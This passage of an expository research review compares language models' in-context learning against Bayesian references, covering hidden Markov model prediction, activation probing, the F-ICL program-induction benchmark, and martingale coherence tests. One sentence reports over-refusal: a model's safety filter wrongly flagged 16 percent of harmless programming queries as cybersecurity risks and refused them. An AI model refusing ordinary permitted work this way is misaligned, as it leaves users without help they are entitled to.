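| n-grams | Pairs did best, but worse than language models | Most tuned versions improved with context much as language models did |
| Spectral learning | Theoretical analysis only | Often dipped before improving on long contexts |
| Small recurrent network and small transformer, trained on the one sequence | Usually worse than language models | Not compared |

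Dai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models consistently outperform the other learners, but their 2026 results contradict this for Baum-Welch. They ran it from ten random starting points, with up to 200 rounds each, and it reached high accuracy on much shorter contexts than the language models needed. The language models' earlier advantage was probably due in part to poor tuning of Baum-Welch.

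Baum-Welch isn't given the tables, so whatever accuracy it reaches is possible without them. Having to learn the tables therefore can't fully explain the language models' slower start on four-state processes. Some of the delay may come from not knowing that the sequence has four hidden states, which Baum-Welch is told, and some from inefficient inference.

The comparison with small networks is also limited. The recurrent network had only eight units in each of its two hidden layers, and Dai and colleagues trained it from scratch on each test sequence. They averaged its results over 16 sequences instead of 4,096. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so its better result shows the value of that training more than the merits of in-context learning.

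In the theoretical analysis of spectral learning, the sequence length that is enough for accurate predictions grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ₂), which is 2 when λ₂ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. Dai and colleagues suggest that language models may learn in a similar way, because they also need more symbols when mixing is slow. This is weak evidence for a shared method, since slow mixing leaves any learner with fewer informative changes of state.

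### Sequences without a known optimum

Dai and colleagues also propose using language models to diagnose real data. They suggest that if accuracy rises slowly or levels off at a low value, the underlying process probably has high entropy or slow mixing. They tried this on records of animal decisions, where no one knows the true process, so no oracle exists.

With more than 1,000 trials in its context, a language model predicted whether mice would choose left or right after a visual cue with an average accuracy of 86.2 percent across seven mice. A hidden Markov model designed by neuroscientists had reached 82.2 percent. In a harder task, where rats had to track changing rewards without a cue, the language model improved only slightly with more context and did much worse than a specialised program found by automated search.

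The rat result shows the weakness of the diagnosis. The specialised program predicted the rats' choices much better, so the data contained regularities that the language model missed. The 2026 experiments included an even simpler case. When both entropies were zero, the sequence was one symbol repeated, and most language models failed to keep predicting it. Dai and colleagues suspect that this is an effect of training on ordinary text. Whatever the cause, low accuracy there does not reflect the difficulty of the sequence.

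### Looking for the algorithm inside

A network's predictions can be close to an oracle's without revealing how the network computes them, as the lookup-table experiments showed. Dai and colleagues therefore examined the activations of Qwen3-1.7B. They first narrowed down the candidate algorithms by comparing their outputs with those of language models. This ruled out Baum-Welch, which learned much faster than the models, and left spectral learning and two kinds of predictor that use a short window of recent symbols. The linear kind adds up a separate contribution from each symbol in the window, while the non-linear kind has a separate prediction for every combination of symbols. Both kinds, which Dai and colleagues call "soft n-grams", learn their weights from the prompt.

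They first compress a layer's activations to a few main directions of variation and use linear regression to test whether these directions encode a quantity from a candidate algorithm, such as the forward filter's probabilities for the hidden states. They then test whether the model uses this information by taking two sequences for which the quantity differs, altering the activations for one to match those for the other, and checking whether the predicted symbol changes as the algorithm implies.

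The alterations range from replacing all the activations at one position to making the smallest change that alters the encoded quantity. Dai and colleagues tested them on 1,024 pairs of sequences per process and compared two processes in detail. In one, the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many symbols. In the other, the state changes quickly and the latest symbol is almost enough to identify the state.

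| Quantity altered | Slow changes, noisy symbols | Fast changes, clear symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Forward filter's state probabilities | Changed predictions, except in the earliest layers | Changed predictions |
| Bigram prediction | Almost no effect | Nearly as effective as the filter's probabilities |
| Spectral state | Weaker than soft n-grams | Strong effect |
| Soft n-gram prediction | Strong effect | Strong effect |

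The regression could recover bigram predictions from the activations in both processes, but altering the activations affected the model's predictions in only one. In the noisy process, the filter's probabilities were also easy to recover from the first few layers, but even replacing all the activations there at the current position failed to redirect the prediction, probably because later layers still had access to the original sequence through the other positions. OLMo 2 1B, which is weak on this task, showed the same pattern throughout. The regression recovered the filter's probabilities well, but replacing the activations had no useful effect.

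Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximate predictions from a limited window rather than carrying out statistically optimal inference. In the noisy process, λ₂ is 0.9, so information about the state ten steps ago still has about a third of its original weight. A predictor with a four-symbol window would lose some of that evidence.

The experiments support soft n-grams over bigrams and spectral learning, but they give less reason to reject the forward filter, since altering its probabilities also changed the model's predictions. The test also favours algorithms that usually agree with the model, even if the model works differently, because Dai and colleagues score each alteration by whether the model's new prediction matches the candidate algorithm's.

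Dai and colleagues found more direct evidence of a limited window in a separate experiment with a much smaller network. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process, so it could store the tables in its weights. Its attention fell mostly on the last six symbols, and its output weights closely matched those of the best linear window predictor. The experiment did not show that the pretrained models have a similar cutoff. A sharper test would change one informative symbol well outside the proposed window and keep all later symbols the same. If the language model's prediction shifted as the forward filter's did, a short window could not explain the shift.

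*Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* also uses the forward filter as the reference, but for much simpler networks. Their memory updates are purely linear, while the filter's update is nonlinear because it rescales the probabilities at every step. The networks still predicted almost as well as the filter, so near-optimal prediction on these processes doesn't require running the exact filter.

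## Language models on short programs: a reference whose prior the model is never told

A reference can start from a prior and learn from the same examples as the language model, rather than knowing the true task. No one can write down the prior that a language model has learned from text, so Zenil and Ozelim (2026) chose the reference's prior themselves in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal standard*. Their benchmark, F-ICL, uses a tiny programming language in which shorter programs are more probable. The models see examples of what a program does, but are told nothing about the language or the prior.

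The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a prior over all computer programs in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The total log loss of a predictor using this prior exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the length of the computable predictor's program. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will run forever. Zenil and Ozelim limit both the length and the running time of programs, so they can compute their version exactly.

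### A posterior over every short program

The language, called F, has five instructions. They move a head along a tape of 128 bits and change the bits under it:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| < | Move one cell left |
| > | Move one cell right |
| + | Flip the current bit |
| [ | If the current bit is 0, jump past the matching ] |
| ] | If the current bit is 1, jump back to just after the matching [ |

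The input starts at the middle of the tape, under the head, and all other cells hold 0. The output is the cells the head has visited by the time the program ends. For example, the program >+< turns the input 10 into 11, because the head moves right, flips the 0 and moves back.

Zenil and Ozelim went through all 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 instructions, left out those with unmatched brackets, and stopped each run after 1,024 steps. A program of L instructions has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is (L + 1) log₂ 6, rounded up. This is the number of bits needed to write the program with six symbols, the sixth being an end marker. The reference's prediction for a new input is then

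probability of output s = (weight of programs that fit all the examples and output s) / (weight of programs that fit all the examples).

A toy version has only four programs:

| Program | Weight | Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Output for 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 32/2048 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| > | 32/2048 | 00 | 10 | 11 |
| ++ | 8/2048 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [+] | 1/2048 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the hidden program is [+], which always sets the first bit to 0, and the task is to predict its output for the input 1. Before any examples, the output 0 has a probability of 33/73 (45 percent), slightly higher than that of the output 10. The example 0 → 0 rules out + and >, which leaves the output 1 with a probability of 8/9. A second example, 11 → 0, rules out ++ and makes the output 0 certain.

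The reference's most probable answer is therefore right, then wrong, then right again, even though the probability of the true program rises at every step, from 1/73 to 1/9 to 1.

F's blank cells are zeros, so its short programs tend to output zeros. In the full benchmark, Zenil and Ozelim correct for this by giving half of the prior weight to a copy of each program that swaps 0 and 1.

### Two kinds of task and one score

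In the *induction* tasks, a model sees zero to eight input-output examples and predicts the output for another input. Zenil and Ozelim gave the models 120 of these tasks, using programs of up to six instructions. The reference for these tasks also uses programs of up to six instructions. Extending it to 13 instructions changed its top answer in only 2 percent of cases.

Each of the 300 *continuation* tasks reveals a single output one bit at a time. The model gives probabilities for the next character, which is 0, 1 or a full stop that marks the end.

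F-ICL compares a model's distribution Q with the reference's distribution P by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

distance = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q.

It is zero for identical distributions and at most one bit. For each kind of task, the score places the model's average distance D between fixed points:

score = 1 − D/(2K) if D is at most K

score = ½ (W − D)/(W − K) if D is greater than K

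K is the distance of a random-keystroke predictor, which gives 0, 1 and the end marker a probability of one third each. W is the distance of the worst possible predictor. The reference therefore scores 1, the random-keystroke predictor one half and the worst predictor 0. If K is 0.2 and W is 0.8, a model at a distance of 0.1 scores 0.75, and one at 0.5 scores 0.25. The overall score averages the two kinds of task.

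### Accurate answers, distant distributions

Zenil and Ozelim tested 105 configurations, counting different providers and numerical precisions of the same model separately. They covered 37 open models and proprietary models from four companies: nine OpenAI releases from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.6 (July 2026); Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Gemini 3 models; xAI's Grok 4.20 and 4.5; and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

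Only 46 models exposed the probabilities that the score needs, and 45 of them scored below one half.

| Predictor | Correct answers after eight examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.5 | 92% | Probabilities not available |
| Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for refusals | 92% | Probabilities not available |
| GPT-5.6 | 86% | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32% | 0.51 |
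| Reference | 100% | 1 |

gpt-oss-20b, the only model to score one half or higher, got about a third of the answers right. Accuracy and score were not significantly correlated across models. Larger models were more accurate but didn't score detectably higher. The scores for OpenAI's newer models come from runs with reasoning switched off, because the company exposes probabilities only in that mode.

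The average configuration answered 62 percent of the induction questions correctly after eight examples, while the reference reached 98 percent after four. A single example moved the model further from the reference in 69 of 81 configurations.

### How a perfect reasoner can score below one half

The prompts mention only a "fixed program", so a model has to supply its own prior. In the toy version, a model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly but initially assigns ++ and [+] equal probability will give the answers 0 and 1 equal probability after the example 0 → 0. Random keystrokes also give these two one-bit answers equal probability, so the model scores exactly one half on the question. If its prior makes [+] three times as likely as ++, it scores 0.34, about the same as GPT-5.6. Neither prior is unreasonable, since in many programming languages "return 0" is at least as short as "return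 the input".

In the benchmark, Zenil and Ozelim scored the KT estimator, which is exact Bayesian inference for a coin of unknown bias. A memoryless version scored 0.41, and one that also used the previous symbol scored 0.45. The language models scored in the same range. A score below one half is therefore not enough to show that a model updates badly, just as the gap between the two regression references did not mean that one of them was not Bayesian.

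Solomonoff's theory does little to solve this problem. Translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, so the choice of language hardly matters for a long enough sequence. But F's longest programs take only 37 bits, and Zenil and Ozelim acknowledge that a translator could be about as long. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note that even universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length.

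The missing experiment is to tell the models the language, the prior and the limits on length and running time. Akram and Vikalo did something similar when they put a dynamical system's matrices in the prompt. If the gap closed, the different prior would have caused the gap, but if it remained, the models would be failing at the calculation. Zenil and Ozelim say they plan to run this control first.

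Another option is to add a reference that doesn't need a prior. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew numerical functions from Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. They compared language models with Gaussian-process regression, which gives a lower bound on the achievable error, and with a rule that copies the output of the nearest earlier input. The copying rule assumes nothing about which functions are likely, so it provides the same standard whatever prior a model has.

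### A test set that the reference predicts badly

The reference would be optimal if Zenil and Ozelim had drawn the tasks from its prior. Doing so would have produced mostly short, simple outputs, so they instead chose equal numbers of continuation tasks for each output length from three to eight bits and for each of three levels of complexity. They also filtered the induction tasks for difficulty.

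In the toy version, this is like choosing ++ and [+] equally often instead of eight times to one. After the example 0 → 0, the reference still assigns probability 8/9 to the answer 1. Its average loss is 1.67 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even guess.

The same thing happened on the benchmark's continuation tasks, where the reference lost 2.65 bits per symbol on average and random keystrokes lost 1.59. Of the 80 configurations with usable results, 39 predicted the actual symbols better than the reference did, so a model can differ greatly from the reference without predicting badly.

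The choice between ending an output and continuing it accounts for 89 percent of the models' average distance from the reference on these tasks. Every output in the test has at least three bits, but after two bits the reference gives the end marker an average probability of 0.82, so a model that correctly expects another bit scores worse.

When Zenil and Ozelim scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 configurations were still further from the reference than random keystrokes, so the main finding doesn't depend on how they selected output lengths. The ranking of the models does depend on the end marker, because ranking them by bits alone gave an order almost unrelated to the full ranking. For example, instruction tuning lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 0.45 to 0.31, but this may mostly reflect a change in where the model predicts an output will end.

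Before the first bit, the median model gave the end marker a probability of 0.44, although the prompt stated that the program produced an output. Zenil and Ozelim suspect that habits from chat formatting affect this probability. Changing the end marker from a full stop to an x cut one small model's distance from 0.47 to 0.23 bits, although part of the drop can come from the model no longer following the format.

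### A limit on total loss

Zenil and Ozelim answer the objection about priors with the limit that kept the total loss from learning to 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely coins. Each hidden program always gives the same output for the same input, so the limit here covers a Bayesian predictor's whole loss on the revealed data, which is at most log₂(1/w) bits if the true program has prior probability w. In the toy version, w is 1/73, so the limit is 6.19 bits. The reference loses 3.02 bits on 0 → 0 and 3.17 bits on 1 → 0. Only [+] is then left, so the reference loses nothing on later outputs. A different prior changes the limit, but no prior that includes the true program allows losses to continue forever at a steady rate.

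Any Bayesian mixture that gives the reference's whole prior a weight of w has the same limit on its extra loss relative to the reference.

On the continuation tasks, the models' total loss exceeded 10 bits on 87 percent of outputs, 20 bits on 39 percent and 40 bits on 13 percent. These losses are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because an average output has 6.5 symbols, including the end marker, and random keystrokes lose about 10 bits on it, while the reference loses about 17. Any Bayesian whose prior gives the true program a probability of one in a million can lose 20 bits. Zenil and Ozelim accept that no finite test can rule out every prior, since a prior can give the true program an arbitrarily small probability.

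They also checked whether the losses were approaching zero by dividing the loss on symbols five to eight by the loss on the first four. The ratio should approach 0 for a learner whose total loss has nearly reached its limit, and 1 for one whose losses continue at a steady rate. It was 0.75 overall, 0.42 for the bits alone and 1.03 for the end marker. The models' predictions of the bits were therefore improving much as a Bayesian's would, but their losses on the end marker were not shrinking. Because every output ends by the ninth symbol, these ratios give little evidence of whether the losses would have stopped.

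The bound doesn't apply to the induction tasks, because the benchmark repeats the same input and never reveals the answer. Zenil and Ozelim nevertheless state in their abstract that no prior explains why models switch away from correct answers as they see more examples. In the toy version, however, the reference switches away from a correct answer after one example. They give a similar counterexample in their appendix and withdraw the claim there.

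The models went from right to wrong 6,545 times and from wrong to right 13,702 times. The reference went from right to wrong 46 times, never after the second example, and from wrong to right 406 times. The models continued to lose correct answers after the second example. A prior over a richer language would keep more programs possible for longer, so it could explain some of these late reversals.

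The errors are better evidence of poor inference. Among wrong answers, 41 percent were exact copies of an output in the examples, and this share rose to 70 percent after eight examples. Some copying would be justified if a program returned the same few outputs for most inputs, but a learner that used the inputs properly should copy less as it saw more of them. Claude Fable 5 without the fallback refused 16 percent of the induction queries because its safety filter wrongly flagged them as a cybersecurity risk, but after eight examples it correctly answered 99 percent of the questions it didn't refuse. The undisclosed prior therefore doesn't prevent a model from finding the correct answer from the same prompt, so the average model's 62 percent must come from weaker inference or from a less suitable prior of its own.

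### Networks trained on programs, and what a universal predictor can't know

An experimenter can remove the mismatch by training a network on data drawn from the prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the outputs of random programs in a language closely related to F. Such a network can learn the prior from its training data, as the coin-flip networks learned theirs.

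Zenil and Ozelim point out that sampling programs doesn't give the exact posterior. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead shortened the program that generated each sequence and used its length to calculate an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. A network whose average loss exceeds this limit has a Bayes gap, but a network below the limit may have one too. F-ICL has an exact reference but tests models that never learned its prior. Training a network on F's programs and scoring it with F-ICL would compare a model trained on the prior with an exact reference. It would also provide a result the benchmark lacks, since no predictor built without access to the reference's own distributions has clearly scored above one half.

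Ebtekar and colleagues extend Solomonoff's predictor by giving it background data, such as a copy of the internet. Their main theorem limits how far any rival can beat it on a sequence x:

(universal predictor's loss) − (rival's loss) ≤ (information about x in the rival's code) + constant

The information term is the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss would fall if the background data also included the rival's code. The proof is that with this code, the universal predictor can run the rival, so it does at most a constant number of bits worse. Any larger advantage the rival had before the code was added must have come from the information in the code.

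For example, a program that stores the text of *Hamlet* can predict the play almost perfectly. A universal predictor without the text does much worse, but only because the program already contains the answer. If the play is in the background data, a short pointer to it removes most of the program's advantage. The theorem shows precisely how comparing a learner with an oracle is unfair, because the oracle's advantage comes from information the learner can't produce by itself.

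F's reference differs from such an oracle because its code describes a simple machine and a rule for weighting programs, so it holds little information about any particular output. By the theorem, a universal predictor with a language model's background knowledge could lose at most a constant number of bits more than the reference, however long the sequence. But the constant is unknown, and on outputs of at most nine symbols it alone could account for the whole gap. Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that frontier systems roughly approximate universal induction. Low F-ICL scores are weak evidence against this, and the theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power.

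### Checks that need no prior

Some tests avoid the choice of prior by comparing a model's predictions with each other. The best known uses a condition called the martingale property, which the Laplace predictor for coins satisfies. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied it to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For data whose order doesn't matter, the condition is

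probability that the next observation is z = probability that the k-th observation from now is z,

for every k, given the same data so far. To estimate the right-hand side, the experimenter lets the model generate the observations in between, reads off its new forecast, and averages over many repetitions.

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5, then 0.8 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. If it generates one flip itself and then predicts the next, its average forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The forecast has changed without any new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". If a model like this filled in the missing half of a drug trial's results, its answers could depend on which patients it filled in first.

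In three experiments on simple synthetic data, the language models satisfied the condition when generating short continuations but deviated from it on longer ones. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian predictor's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This claim is too broad if it means that no prior could produce the behaviour. A sequence model's forecast for a later observation is by definition an average over what might come before it, so the test checks whether the model treats the next observation and later ones alike. Someone who thinks a coin wears down with use would fail the test but could still be a perfect Bayesian. The experimenters knew that the order of the draws was irrelevant, and the results do show that the models didn't treat the data that way.

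The test also has to use the model's own samples instead of real data. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) proves that the property holds under the predictor's own prior, not under the process that produced the data. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the Laplace predictor's average forecast for heads rises from 0.5 to 0.57 after one flip because it is learning. The paper also distinguishes coherence over time from good predictions at each step, since a predictor can be optimal at every step under some prior but need a different prior each time.

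Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context, and recorded the exact probability it gave each option. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

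Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. Even a model that satisfied the property exactly could be doing something trivial. The Laplace predictor satisfies it on flips sampled from its own predictions, though it only counts them. A language model that repeated its earlier answers in proportion to their frequency would also satisfy it, whether or not those answers were good.

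*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities are coherent before any comparison with a Bayesian oracle. It elicits probabilities for yes-or-no questions about future events in separate conversations, then looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 in one conversation and gives its opposite 0.5 in another, a bettor using those probabilities would pay up to 1.10 for two tickets that together always return 1. No single probability distribution fits both answers, so a distance between the model's "posterior" and the oracle's would have no clear meaning.
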